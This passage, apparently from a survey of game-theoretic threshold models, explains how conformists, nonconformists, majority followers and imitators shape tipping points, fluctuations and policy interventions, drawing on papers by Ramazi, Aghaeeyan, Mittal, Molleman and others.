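| 40% | 55% | A quarter |
| 60% | 70% | A quarter |
| 70% | 85% | All |

A change therefore needs a lot of nonconformists here, because no conformist will join until 35% of the population has. It needs far fewer if some conformists have low thresholds. Take the smooth distribution that Ishikawa and Fontanari used, in which a share 3x² − 2x³ of the conformists prefer A. In their calculation, A took over once slightly more than one ninth of the population was committed to it. Nonconformists can have nearly the same effect:

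| 12% of the population are | Final prevalence, starting from zero | Conformists who end up playing A |
|---|---|---|
| Conformists like the rest | 0% | None |
| Committed to A | 100% | All |
| Nonconformists with a threshold of 0.8 | 80% | 90% |

Below 80% prevalence, these nonconformists all want to play A, as committed members do. When prevalence reaches 80%, they begin to switch away from A, and in equilibrium only about one in ten of them still plays it. The conformists they attracted make up nearly all of the 80%. This outcome depends heavily on the nonconformists' threshold. If it were 0.2, they would stop wanting to play A at 20% and the change would stall there.

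Adding one nonconformist can sometimes change where a population settles. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person breaks a window and everyone else waits to see at least two rioters. If we add a nonconformist who will riot as long as no more than 50 others do, she joins the first rioter. The two people with a threshold of 2 then join them, and if people get turns in order of their thresholds, the riot keeps growing. Once more than 50 others are rioting, she goes home, but the other 100 people all end up rioting.

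*The impact of anticonformity on the diffusion of innovation* (Abramiuk-Szurlej, 2025) finds the same pattern in a model without fixed types. At each turn, a randomly chosen person may decide independently. Otherwise she looks at four random people, and if all four agree, she either copies them or does the opposite. Suppose people decide independently in 10% of turns, and choose the innovation three quarters of the time when they do. Starting from zero, the model's equation gives a final adoption of about 12% if nobody ever opposes the group, and about 87% if people oppose it in 10% of turns. But without opposition, a population already past the tipping point would reach 97%. So opposing the group helps an innovation when hardly anyone has it, and holds it back once nearly everyone does.

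### Nonconformists on a network

Mittal, Constantino and Vasconcelos study the most detailed model of this effect in *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*. People on a network choose between A and B, and a person's gain from choosing A rather than B is

Δo + w(number of neighbours playing A − number playing B).

Here Δo is how much she prefers A to B, apart from what her neighbours choose, and w is how much she cares about each neighbour's choice. w is positive for a conformist and negative for a nonconformist. People revise one at a time and almost always choose the better option.

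*Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations* (Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues, 2025) uses the same payoffs for conformists and shows that someone with k neighbours has a threshold of k/2 − Δo/(2w) neighbours. The formula also works for nonconformists, whose w is negative. Suppose a conformist with w = 1 and a nonconformist with w = −1 each have 20 neighbours and like A better by 10. The conformist plays A when at least 5 neighbours do, and the nonconformist plays it when at most 15 do. With 100 neighbours each, their thresholds would be 45 and 55, because people's own tastes count for less when they have more neighbours to agree or disagree with.

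In the 2024 paper's first set of simulations, half of a population of 2,000 prefer A and half prefer B. If conformity is strong and nonconformists are few, the population sticks with whichever option was dominant at the start, and many people play the one they like less. As the share of nonconformists increases, people quite suddenly start playing what they prefer.

An example without a network shows why. Suppose half of each type prefers A. Conformists have a threshold of 0.2 if they prefer A and 0.8 if they prefer B, and nonconformists have the reverse. Everybody starts on A. While A's prevalence is above 80%, all conformists want to play A and all nonconformists want to play B. If 10% of people are nonconformists, prevalence stops at 90%, and half the population is playing the option it likes less. If 25% are nonconformists, prevalence falls toward 75%, but once it passes below 80%, the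 conformists who prefer B start switching to B and the nonconformists who prefer A return to A. Prevalence settles at 50%, with everybody playing the option they prefer. The dividing line between the two outcomes is at 20% nonconformists.

If the nonconformists were replaced with people who follow their own preferences and ignore everyone else, only half of these people would leave A, so they would have to make up more than 40% of the population to bring the prevalence of A below 80%. This agrees with the simulations, in which a population needed about half as many nonconformists as people who ignore others.

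In a network, people with many neighbours can have more influence than others, because when one of them breaks with the majority, many people's counts change. When Mittal, Constantino and Vasconcelos put the nonconformists in the best-connected positions, the population needed only a fifth as many.

The second set of simulations has 1,000 people who all like A at first and gradually come to prefer B. Conformists can stay on A long after they would all be better off with B. Nonconformists leave A first, which lowers the pressure on their conformist neighbours, who then follow. The switch happens faster when there are more nonconformists, but afterwards nonconformists tend to return to A because it is now rare. People's average satisfaction therefore peaks at a certain share of nonconformists and falls beyond it.

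If preferences keep swinging, nonconformists switch before the other option has become better. They lose something by switching early, the best-connected most of all, but conformists gain because their choices keep up better with the changes. People who ignore others switch only when their own preference changes, so conformists lag behind. A minority permanently committed to B would help with the first switch but hinder the next one.

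These results come from simulations in which conformists count a nonconformist neighbour like any other. According to the paper, the effect would disappear if conformists could recognise nonconformists and chose to disregard them. The paper also doesn't assume that people's preferences are good for society, so a population that expresses them more freely may adopt a harmful norm sooner.

### Temporary pushes and lasting changes

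A sponsor who wants more people to play A can pay them for a while or change their payoffs for good. Suppose the 60/30/10 population has settled at 70%, and the late conformists are stag hunters with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3. Their threshold is 0.75, as before. At 70%, A earns them 2.8 and B earns them 3, so any bonus above 0.2 will persuade them. (In the population without nonconformists, with nobody playing A, the bonus would have to be 3.)

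Once the sponsor offers the bonus, late conformists switch to A as they get their turns, and prevalence passes 75% after about 0.2 turns each. The sponsor can then stop paying, because late conformists now earn more from A than from B even without the bonus. The rest of them switch too, and prevalence rises to 85%. If the sponsor stopped at 74%, those who had switched would gradually switch back to B.

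Since a bonus for playing A shifts a person's threshold, we can compare interventions by the thresholds they produce:

| What changes | Prevalence before | While the change lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late conformists' threshold falls to 0.72 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Late conformists' threshold falls to 0.65 | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Nonconformists' threshold rises to 0.95 | 85% | 95% | 85% |
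| Nonconformists' threshold falls to 0.65 | 85% | 65% | 70% |

Lowering the late conformists' threshold to 0.72 leaves the population at 70%, however long the change lasts, because 70% is still an equilibrium. Lowering it to 0.65 removes that equilibrium, and the population doesn't return to 70% after the change ends. *Changing the Game* (2026) applies the same test to institutional reform. A small subsidy for a new practice fails if the old equilibrium remains, and removing the old option may work better.

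Keeping prevalence at 95% would take a lasting change, because no equilibrium of the original population is that high. As soon as the nonconformists' threshold returned to 0.85, they would start switching to the other strategy. A temporary push can permanently move a population only to a stable equilibrium that exists without the push.

The last row shows that a temporary setback can have a lasting effect. Suppose a scare makes the nonconformists less willing to play A for a while. As they switch away from A, its prevalence falls below 75% and the late conformists switch too. When the scare ends, the nonconformists return to A but the late conformists don't, so prevalence stops at 70% instead of returning to 85%.

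*Green transitions* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2025) models households that choose between a clean and a polluting product, such as electric and petrol cars, and like the clean one more as it becomes more common. In its example, pollution does enough harm to justify a permanent 20% tax on the polluting product, but an economy that starts at the polluting equilibrium stays there until the tax reaches 31%. The best policy is to raise the tax to 31%, wait for people to switch, and then cut it to 20%. The extra 11 points are no longer needed after the switch because the clean equilibrium sustains itself, but the 20% tax stays because any remaining pollution still does harm.

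The wait can be long if households replace their cars only every few years, because the share of clean cars on the road then rises slowly. If the push ends too early, the transition stalls and reverses.

One-off payments run the same risk. In the 2025 paper by Mittal and colleagues, a sponsor pays selected people just enough to switch at the start and then stops intervening, and anyone can switch back. The cheapest way to reach 90% adoption was usually to pay the people who already liked the new option best. Well-connected people influence more neighbours, but they cost more to persuade, and their many neighbours on the old option may draw them back. When nobody could switch back, paying well-connected people was cheapest in more cases. Earlier studies of threshold models recommended paying the most resistant people, but they assumed that everyone costs the same to persuade.

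According to *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, the same intervention can set off rapid change, have little effect or cause a backlash, depending on how social preferences vary within the population and how much the new behaviour costs people.

In practice, a sponsor rarely knows where the tipping point is. Van der Ploeg and Venables consider a government that has one chance to choose a subsidy, where 1 means no subsidy, and expects the tipping point to be at 1.5. If the government is nearly certain of this, the best subsidy is slightly higher, at 1.55, because a small extra cost makes success much more likely. The best subsidy rises to 1.6 with more uncertainty, but drops suddenly to 1.2 when uncertainty increases further. At that point even a large subsidy might well fall short, so the government does better to spend little and accept that the switch probably won't happen.

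## Why do some small mixed populations never settle?

A small population of conformists and nonconformists may have no state in which everybody is content. The equation for large populations doesn't show this because it ignores the effect of a single person's switch. In a small group, one switch can move x across another person's threshold, and when that person switches in response, x can cross a third person's threshold.

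### A chase between two people

Ramazi and Roohi use volunteering as an example. Some people join a volunteer group only once enough others have, because they expect a tiny group to fail or to be a burden. Others feel a duty to join when nobody else will, but see no need once enough people have. Suppose Carla is the first sort of person (a conformist), Nora is the second (a nonconformist), and they watch only each other:

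| Nora | Carla | Who wants to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | Nora, because nobody has volunteered |
| In | Out | Carla, because Nora has joined |
| In | In | Nora, because Carla is already helping |
| Out | In | Carla, because she is on her own |

When Carla leaves, both are out again and the loop restarts. Exactly one of them is discontented in each state, so there is no equilibrium. Their exact thresholds don't matter, because each sees a prevalence of either 0% or 100%. If each turn goes to one of them at random, on average half the turns change nothing and a full loop takes eight turns.

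We can't use the score that explained why conformists stop switching, or its negative, which we used for nonconformists, because Carla's switches raise the score and Nora's lower it. No other score could rise with every switch either, because the two women keep returning to where they started.

### A loop in a crowd of 42

Larger groups can contain the same chase. Ramazi and Roohi's main example has 42 people in nine groups. Each person's threshold is a headcount of the others playing A. The population can end up in three ways, depending on its starting state and the order of turns:

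| Group | People | Threshold | 18–20 A-players | 7–12 A-players | 31 A-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconformists | 4 | 18 | Keep switching | A | B |
| Nonconformists | 3 | 9 | B | Keep switching | B |
| Nonconformists | 1 | 8 | B | Keep switching | B |
| Nonconformists | 3 | 7 | B | Keep switching | B |
| Conformists | 3 | 5 | A | A | A |
| Conformists | 2 | 10 | A | Keep switching | A |
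| Conformists | 10 | 14 | A | B | A |
| Conformists | 1 | 19 | Keep switching | B | A |
| Conformists | 15 | 25 | B | B | A |

Only the state with 31 A-players is an equilibrium. In that state all the conformists play A, and there are enough of them that every conformist keeps playing A and every nonconformist avoids it.

When 18 to 20 people are playing A, the population repeats four steps. Suppose 19 people are playing A, including all four nonconformists with a threshold of 18 but not the one conformist with a threshold of 19.

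1. The lone conformist sees 19 others playing A and joins them, making 20.
2. Each of the four nonconformists now sees 19 others, one more than she tolerates. The first to get a turn leaves, making 19.
3. The lone conformist now sees only 18 others and leaves, making 18.
4. The nonconformist who left sees 18 others, which she tolerates, and returns, making 19.

The lone conformist is in Carla's position, and whichever nonconformist leaves is in Nora's. The other 37 people never switch. Only one kind of move is possible at each step, so the order of turns affects how long each step takes but not the sequence of moves. With random turns, a full loop takes about 137 turns on average, or a little over three per person.

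As the headcount hovers between 18 and 20, the conformist always joins just before a nonconformist leaves. An observer might well blame the movement on people's mistakes, but random mistakes would change the headcount in no particular order.

The loop with 7 to 12 A-players is less regular. Seven people always play A, which is few enough to attract the nonconformists with thresholds of 7, 8 and 9. As they join, the number of A-players can reach 10, and then the two conformists with a threshold of 10 join. That makes A too common for the nonconformists who started the rise. They stop playing A, the two conformists follow, and the number falls again. Nine people take part, and they pass through 36 states in an order that depends on who gets turns.

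From some starting points, which of the three outcomes occurs depends only on the order of turns. Suppose nobody plays A at first. If the four nonconformists with a threshold of 18 join early, followed by one with a threshold of 9 and the three most willing conformists, the population enters the 7–12 loop. If all 11 nonconformists join before any of them reconsiders, A can spread to every conformist, and the population ends up at 31 once the nonconformists leave. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* includes a similar example with people who copy high earners, where the same start can lead to either an equilibrium or endless fluctuation.

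### Sets that a population can't leave

Each loop is an invariant set, a collection of states that the population never leaves after entering, whatever the order of turns. An equilibrium is an invariant set with one state. A population in an invariant set that contains no equilibrium must keep fluctuating.

Ramazi and Roohi proved that the following procedure always yields invariant sets. It starts with a guess about which people will always play A. For the 7–12 loop, the guess is the four nonconformists with a threshold of 18 and the three conformists with a threshold of 5. The procedure then finds the highest headcount the others could produce. Nonconformists add the most if they take turns from the lowest threshold to the highest, because each can then join before the headcount is too high for her. Here they raise it from 7 to 10, and the other two conformists raise it to 12. The nonconformists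 in the guess will stay, since 12 is low enough for them. Finally, the procedure has people leave in the order that brings the headcount as low as possible, to check which conformists would remain.

In the 42-person example, the procedure finds both loops and the equilibrium, and Ramazi and Roohi found nothing else in their simulations. They also proved simpler, somewhat loose limits on the headcount of 6 to 13 for one loop and 15 to 24 for the other.

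They also worked out when an invariant set is stable, using a strict definition. If one person is on the wrong strategy, the population must never get more than one person's switch away from the set. The 18–20 loop and the equilibrium meet this condition, but the 7–12 loop does not. If one of the seven people who always play A strays to B, an extra nonconformist may start playing A in her place, leaving the population two switches away. But after a single slip, the number of people playing A still can't exceed 13, and the next group of conformists switches to A only at 14, so it takes at least two slips to move the population from this loop to a different outcome.

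Finding every loop in a given population is still difficult because who always plays A depends on how high and low the headcount can go, which in turn depends on who always plays A. The procedure avoids this circularity by guessing, but there is no proof that it finds every invariant set in every population. It is also not known when the sets it finds are as small as possible. A set that is too large could include states that the population visits once and never returns to.

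Ramazi and Roohi's example proves their conclusion that fluctuations need neither mistakes nor a complicated network of contacts. They go further and suggest that observed fluctuations are likely to come from the decision rules themselves. This is plausible for a few dozen volunteers or competing firms, but they also mention fashion trends and political parties' changing fortunes, which involve far more people.

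### What happens as the population grows

In *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated a mixed population at eight sizes, doubling from 30 people to 3,840. The shares and thresholds of its groups stayed the same:

- Nonconformists, 40% of the population, with a threshold of 0.885.
- Conformists, 10%, with a threshold of 0.89.
- Other conformists, 50%, with thresholds from 0.21 to 0.604.

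Each population size was simulated 100 times, with varying starting states and turn orders and an average of 30 turns per person. As population size increased, the highest and lowest long-run prevalence moved closer together and eventually merged.

We can see why by converting the two highest thresholds, 0.885 and 0.89, into headcounts:

| Population | Nonconformists' threshold | Conformists' threshold | Headcount that satisfies everybody | Range the rules allow |
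|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.55 | 26.7 | None | 24 to 30 |
| 60 | 53.1 | 53.4 | None | 48 to 60 |
| 120 | 106.2 | 106.8 | None | 95 to 119 |
| 240 | 212.4 | 213.6 | 213 | 213 only |

In the group of 30, the nonconformists are all content when 27 people play A, because those playing A see 26 others playing it and those playing B see 27. But the conformists with the threshold of 0.89 are not content, because those playing A see too few others playing it and want to switch to B, while those playing B see enough and want to switch to A. In the population of 240, the whole number 213 lies between the two thresholds. When 213 people play A, the nonconformists are content, and the conformists with the higher threshold are content to play B.

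The range that the rules allow stays at about 20 percentage points across the first three population sizes, but its ends become very hard to reach as the population grows. The population reaches the top only if all the conformists in the 0.89 group join before any nonconformist leaves. From the best possible starting state, the chance of going straight to the top is 1 in 91 with 30 people and about 1 in 230 billion with 120.

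The loops in the 42-person population disappear even sooner as it grows. If every group doubles in size and people keep the same thresholds as shares of the others, the thresholds of 18 and 19 become 36.4 and 38.5. Everybody in the groups that took part in the four-step loop is then satisfied when 37 people play A. With random turns, the population of 84 always settles, with 19, 37 or 62 people playing A (23%, 44% or 74%). The stable equilibria of the large-population model are almost identical, at 22%, 44% and 74%, so each loop went around a point where a larger population would settle.

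In Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's simulations, too, the range of each fluctuation contained an equilibrium of the large-population model at which a group of nonconformists is split between the two strategies. They don't know whether this is always true.

In another of their examples, they report that a population of 28 or 56 people either settles with 39% playing A or fluctuates around 86%, and that the fluctuation disappears in larger populations. The large-population model has stable equilibria at the same two values. However, the fluctuation doesn't follow from the rules they give. Near 86%, all the conformists want to play A, so only nonconformists could keep switching. Nonconformists leave themselves out of the count, so they should settle, with 25 of the 28 people playing A. If they counted themselves, the number playing A would alternate between 24 and 25, but larger populations would then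 keep alternating too. The threshold is exactly 24 out of 28, so a rounding error in the simulation may have created the fluctuation.

### Why large populations stay near equilibrium

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's proof doesn't require finding the loops. It has four steps:

1. Describe the state of the population by the number of A-players in each group. Given this state, the chance of each possible next state depends on nothing that happened earlier. (The total number of A-players wouldn't be enough, because the next switch depends on which people are playing A.)
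2. Compare the random process with the continuous model. As the previous section noted, the luck of the draw nearly cancels out in a large population. For any fixed length of time, the chance that the population strays noticeably from the model therefore goes to zero as N grows.
3. Show that the continuous model always converges. Away from the thresholds, prevalence alone determines whether A is spreading or shrinking. To go round in a cycle, prevalence would have to pass the same value once on the way up and once on the way down, which is impossible.
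4. Extend the comparison to the long run. The second step covers only a fixed length of time, and small errors might add up over a longer one. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi use a general theorem by Roth and Sandholm to rule this out. As N grows, the random process spends nearly all its time near states that the continuous model can keep returning to. Because this model always converges, those states are just its equilibria.

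The third step works because everybody responds to the same x. Two separate populations that respond to each other have two prevalences, and changes in each can drive changes in the other in a lasting cycle, as the next section explains.

The resulting theorem assumes that a population's groups, shares and thresholds stay fixed as N increases. For any margin around the equilibria of the continuous model, however narrow, the share of time that the population spends inside it in the long run goes to 100% as N goes to infinity. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi conclude that the amplitude of any fluctuation in prevalence goes to zero with probability one. The result doesn't depend on how people break ties or whether they count themselves.

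### How much the theorem covers

The theorem doesn't rule out fluctuations in any particular population, and it gives no size at which they become negligible. In the simulated population, the critical thresholds were 0.005 apart, so a whole number of people was certain to fit between them once the population exceeded 200. If the thresholds had been 0.0001 apart, that might have taken 10,000 people. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of groups. If everybody has a slightly different threshold, the gaps between thresholds shrink as fast as the population grows. The same averaging should still keep fluctuations small in large populations, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

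Some populations never settle, whatever their size. If nonconformists count themselves, the number of people playing a given strategy can alternate forever between two neighbouring values. This matters less as the population grows, because one person is a smaller share of it.

The theorem's assumptions exclude populations in which two groups share a threshold, but these can also lack an equilibrium. Suppose half the population are conformists and half are nonconformists, all with a threshold of one half, and each person leaves herself out when working out prevalence. There is no equilibrium for any even population size, and the two-person case is Carla and Nora's chase. Someone who controlled the order of moves could make prevalence swing between 0% and 100% by letting all the conformists move before any nonconformist, then all the nonconformists before any conformist.

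This doesn't happen when turns are random. Among 100 people, the chance that all 50 conformists get a turn before any nonconformist does is about 1 in 10²⁹. Prevalence tends to move back towards one half whenever it drifts away, and its typical (root-mean-square) distance from one half is at most 1/√(2N), which is about 7 percentage points for 100 people and 0.7 for 10,000.

The theorem also assumes a well-mixed population. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave open whether it extends to networks, even simple ones in which everybody has the same number of neighbours. It can't extend unchanged to every network, because a city made up of half a million pairs like Carla and Nora would contain a million people who never settle. The share of people volunteering in the city would barely change, however, because the pairs would be at different points in their loops.

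Finally, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi assume that payoffs are straight lines in x, so that each person has one threshold. Curved payoffs can give people two, like the stranger who avoids both empty and packed restaurants. This alone shouldn't cause large swings in a large population. If people revise one at a time and respond to the current x, prevalence still determines whether A spreads or shrinks, so it still can't go round in a cycle. (When everybody revises at once, it can.)

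### Large swings in real data

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi extend the theorem to populations that include imitators in their 2026 paper. In their flu-shot example, enrolment fluctuates noticeably with 100 people and less with 200 or 400. They infer that if real enrolment swings widely, the cause is probably something outside the population, such as a change in infection rates, a new policy or a supply problem.

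The inference is reasonable if the model's other assumptions hold. But a large population can also keep swinging when people respond to old information. Suppose everybody in a large town is a free rider who wants a booking only while at most half the town has one. Each person gets a reminder every two weeks on average, and the figure they see for current bookings is always a week old. When bookings reach 50%, people keep booking for another week because the figure they see is still below 50%, which takes bookings to about 70%. The same delay on the way down takes them to about 30%, and the swings continue forever, with the same size in a bigger town.

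The people in Arthur's bar problem had only past attendance to go on, and attendance kept swinging there too. Nothing from outside disturbed them.

Even when an outside event does start a swing, it may have been small. The temporary scare in the previous section, for example, permanently lowered prevalence from 85% to 70%, so a search for a cause as large and lasting as the change would fail.

Comparing towns of different sizes could help separate these explanations. Loops like the one in the 42-person example should fade as towns get bigger, while swings caused by old information should not. If an outside event such as a vaccine shortage is responsible, bookings in neighbouring towns should change at about the same time. Swings caused by old information need not coincide unless something set them off together.

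## What changes when some people follow the majority or the highest earners, whatever their own payoffs?

Everyone so far has chosen the strategy with the higher payoff for her. A majority follower takes the more common strategy regardless of her payoff, and a minority follower takes the less common one. Many papers also call these followers conformists and nonconformists, although both ignore payoffs. An imitator copies whoever has the highest payoff, even if that person's payoffs are very different from her own.

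### A fixed threshold of one half

In a single population with two strategies, majority followers make the same choices as conformists with a threshold of one half, and minority followers make the same choices as nonconformists with that threshold. The earlier results about where populations settle therefore apply to them too.

People who follow the majority can earn less than they would by choosing the other strategy. If 60% of hunters are hunting stags, a majority follower joins them and earns 2.4, when she would have earned 2.6 hunting hares. If 90% of the hawk-dove population is fighting, she fights too and earns 0.4, when she would have earned 1.1 by not fighting. A bonus for hunting stags lowers the threshold of a hunter who chooses by her own payoff, but a majority follower's threshold stays at 1/2 however large the bonus is.

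### Two groups that react to each other

Majority followers matter more when there are two populations. Suppose poachers and rangers each choose between a northern and a southern forest. Rangers want to be where most poachers are, and poachers want to be where most rangers aren't. They chase each other much as Carla and Nora did:

| Most poachers are in the | Most rangers are in the | Who wants to move |
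|---|---|---|
| North | North | Poachers, to the south |
| South | North | Rangers, to the south |
| South | South | Poachers, to the north |
| North | South | Rangers, to the north |

A single large population can't loop like this because its prevalence can't both rise and fall through the same value (see the previous section). Here, the share of poachers in the north does both, falling through 40% when most rangers are there and rising through 40% when most are in the south.

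If everybody plays a best response, the loop dies away. Suppose both groups are large, people revise one at a time, and the share of each group in the north initially swings 10 percentage points either side of 50%. The swing falls to 5.6 points after one loop and to 1.1 after ten.

Now suppose 10% of each group are majority followers, who go wherever most of their own group goes. When the other rangers start to leave the north, these rangers stay until the majority has left. The delay gives the poachers time to move further before the rangers catch up. The swings then settle at 10 points either side of one half, whether they started larger or smaller, and continue forever, however large the two groups are. Each loop takes about 0.9 turns per person. Minority followers would damp the swings.

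Kaniovski, Kryazhimskii and Young (1997), in *Learning Equilibria in Games Played by Heterogeneous Populations*, proved that lasting cycles can occur in a model with two populations. Members of each population see a random sample of past choices, then sometimes play a best response to the other population and sometimes imitate their own. In the published version, *Adaptive dynamics in games played by heterogeneous populations*, Kaniovski, Kryazhimskiy and Young (2000) mixed best responders with people who do what the majority does and people who do the opposite. They found that cycles can persist even when the people who don't best-respond are an arbitrarily small share of the population.

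According to a review of *Adaptive dynamics in games played by heterogeneous populations*, play usually stays close to one of the game's stable equilibria when a small share of people are imitators. The exception is in games whose only equilibrium has a mixture of both strategies on each side. If at least one side's mixture is exactly half and half, and people see large enough samples, play doesn't converge to that equilibrium, however few imitators there are.

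Both conditions matter in the forest example. If rangers were in equilibrium with 70% in the north, small disturbances would never change which forest had the majority, so the majority followers would all stay in the north and couldn't keep a small swing going. Small samples weaken the effect because people often misjudge which side has the majority when the split is nearly even. If 10% of people follow the majority, a lasting cycle needs samples of more than about 155 people.

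In the forest example, an "arbitrarily small" share of majority followers also causes only a small swing. The swing on either side of one half equals their share, so if they made up 1% of the population, each group would stay between 49% and 51%.

Cycles can also arise within a single group. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies one large population of payoff maximisers, majority followers and people who avoid the crowd. Each person chooses once, after seeing what share of earlier arrivals took each option. The shares always converge when there are two options but can cycle when there are three or more, because it then takes at least two numbers to describe how the population is divided. The paper's example is a concert queue with three levels of service. Some customers take a higher price as a sign of quality but would rather enter free than pay the highest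 price, so their preferences are circular. A smaller share of these customers is enough to produce a cycle when other customers avoid the crowd.

### Majority-following as an extra payoff

Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, give each person both habits. In a share γ (the Greek letter gamma) of her revisions she tends to follow the majority, and in the rest she tends to copy people with higher payoffs. To see where this leads, they treat majority-following as a coordination game in which anyone who matches the other player gets s and anyone who doesn't gets nothing. They then take a weighted average of this game and the real one:

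| | The other person plays A | The other person plays B |
|---|---|---|
| She plays A | (1 − γ)a + γs | (1 − γ)b |
| She plays B | (1 − γ)c | (1 − γ)d + γs |

Majority-following therefore adds γs to each of the two gains from matching, while the weight on the original gains falls to 1 − γ. Putting the new payoffs into the usual formula gives

τ = [(1 − γ)(d − b) + γs] / [(1 − γ)D + 2γs].

As before, τ is a tipping point if both gains are positive and a stable mixture if both are negative, and one strategy takes over if their signs differ. With s = 4, the three games from earlier change as follows:

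| Revisions that follow the majority | Prisoner's dilemma | Hawk-dove | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All defect | 67% fight | Tipping point at 67% |
| 10% | All defect | 74% fight | Tipping point at 63% |
| 25% | All defect | All fight | Tipping point at 59% |
| 50% | Tipping point at 71% | Tipping point at 40% | Tipping point at 55% |
| All | Tipping point at 50% | Tipping point at 50% | Tipping point at 50% |

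In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators could gain 2 by defecting. Once more than a third of revisions follow the majority, conformity outweighs that temptation, and a population that is already cooperating keeps doing so. Conformity doesn't help cooperation get started, because in a population of defectors, following the majority and following payoffs both lead to defection.

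The hawk-dove game changes the most. Two thirds of the population fight when everyone follows their own payoffs, so a little majority-following produces even more fighters. When between a fifth and a third of revisions follow the majority, everybody ends up fighting and earning 0, compared with 1.33 when everyone follows their own payoffs. Above a third, the population can also end up with everyone giving way and earning 2, if few enough people were fighting at the start. In the stag hunt, majority-following only moves the tipping point towards one half, making the better outcome somewhat easier to reach.

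Adding a coordination game only approximates how people copy a majority, so Molleman and colleagues also modelled groups of 30 in which people compare themselves with one other person at a time and change strategy with some randomness. The results largely agreed with the approximation. Majority-following also made groups settle on a single strategy sooner, especially in the hawk-dove game, where learning from payoffs alone can keep both strategies in use for a long time.

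### Does following the majority help cooperation?

Some theorists of cultural evolution had argued that copying the majority helps cooperation spread, because it makes each group more uniform and groups of cooperators can then outdo groups of defectors. Molleman and colleagues tested this argument with a population of 1,000, divided into 10 to 200 groups and starting from a single cooperator. People mostly learned within their group, where defecting pays more. Occasionally they compared payoffs with a member of another group, which favours cooperation because cooperative groups earn more.

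As majority-following replaced learning from payoffs, cooperation became more likely to spread to every group, but it did even better when people copied others at random instead of following the majority. The gain came from having fewer people learn from payoffs, which reward defection within a group, so it doesn't support the argument. Following the majority itself hurt cooperation, because a lone cooperator in a group of defectors is under pressure from the majority as well as from the payoffs. Molleman and colleagues concluded that majority-following hinders the evolution of cooperation.

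That conclusion depends on how cooperation spreads. They note that another simulation found that following the majority helped cooperation when whole groups replaced other groups, but cooperation still couldn't evolve when cooperators had to enter new groups one by one. They also left out possible benefits of uniform groups, such as greater trust.

Simulations on networks have given results more favourable to cooperation. *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) simulates a prisoner's dilemma in which some players learn from their neighbours' payoffs and others follow the majority of their neighbours. Cooperation is more common when enough randomly chosen players follow the majority than when none do. The majority followers smooth the boundaries between clusters of cooperators and defectors, which makes it harder for defectors to invade.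 Cooperation is more common still if the majority followers are players with few connections, but much less common if they are the best-connected players.

Molleman and colleagues' objection applies to the first of these findings, because cooperation can rise simply because fewer people learn from payoffs. Szolnoki and Perc make a similar point about the case in which well-connected people follow the majority, where they attribute the gradual rise in cooperation to payoffs no longer mattering once everyone follows the majority. The finding about who should follow the majority is more secure, since it compares populations with the same number of majority followers.

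The effect of conformity on cooperation also depends on the type of network. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, simulated 1,000 people who contribute to shared pots with their neighbours and differ in how much weight they give to payoffs and to what their neighbours do. Conformity helped cooperation when people stood in a circle and interacted with those nearby, but made almost no difference when a few of those links were replaced with long-distance ones. On networks with a few very well-connected people, it reduced cooperation because those people were swayed by their neighbours instead of leading them towards cooperation. Szolnoki and Perc found benefits on this last kind of network, but they divided each player's payoff by her number of neighbours, which removes much of the advantage of being well connected. So there is no general answer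 to whether majority-following helps cooperation, and the case that it helps in well-mixed groups is weak.

### Why majority followers might survive in a hawk-dove game

Molleman and colleagues suggest that a hawk-dove population could keep both strategies if its members used different rules. The majority followers would all do the same thing, and the others could profit by doing the opposite. *Conformism across games* (Rozzi, 2025) models this with majority followers and rational players, who play best responses but lose some payoff to the mental effort of finding them. Whichever type does better becomes more common.

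While majority followers make up less than half the population, the rational players adjust until fighting and giving way earn the same payoff, which is 1.33 in the hawk-dove game used here. Majority followers also earn 1.33, but they don't lose any of it to the effort of thinking, as rational players do, so their share grows. Rozzi shows that majority followers therefore make up at least half of any stable population, however small that loss is.

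Once they are the majority, they can determine the outcome. Suppose thinking costs 1. One stable population has two thirds majority followers, who all give way, and one third rational players, who all fight:

| Population | Who fights | Earnings after the cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All rational (not stable) | Two thirds | 0.33 each |
| Two thirds majority followers, who give way | The rational third | 1.67 each |
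| All majority followers, who fight | Everyone | 0 each |

The last row is also stable, because a rational player who gave way while everyone else fought would earn 1 but lose it to the cost of thinking. So when this cost is high enough, the population may be much better or worse off than if everyone were rational, depending on which strategy the majority followers happen to share.

The first step of the argument would support any rule that takes little effort. While rational players keep the two strategies equally profitable, someone who always gives way or tosses a coin earns as much as a majority follower, with even less effort. Rozzi's model therefore explains why people might not bother to calculate, but not why they would follow the majority in particular.

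### Copying the highest earners

An imitator copies the strategy of whoever has the highest payoff in the population. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi regard this as a reasonable rule for someone who can't work out her own payoffs but can see who is doing well. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* gives the examples of investors who follow the most successful traders and mothers who adopt an influential homeopath's view of vaccination.

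Copying the highest earners can leave a person worse off if their payoffs differ from hers. In the town with two messaging apps, suppose half the residents use each app. People who prefer A earn 2 from using it, and people who prefer B earn 1 from using B. An imitator who prefers B sees that the highest earners use A, so she copies them and earns 0.5 instead of the 1 she would have earned from B.

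All imitators make the same choice at any given time, whatever their own payoffs. In the town, the best-paid user of A earns 4x and the best-paid user of B earns 2(1 − x), so every imitator switches to A when x, the share of residents using A, reaches one third. Without imitators, the town had a stable split with 40% using A, but that split disappears if 60% of each group become imitators. If A starts at 40%, all the imitators choose it, which pushes its share past two thirds, and the remaining fans of B then switch too. If A starts at 30%, the imitators all choose B and A dies out.

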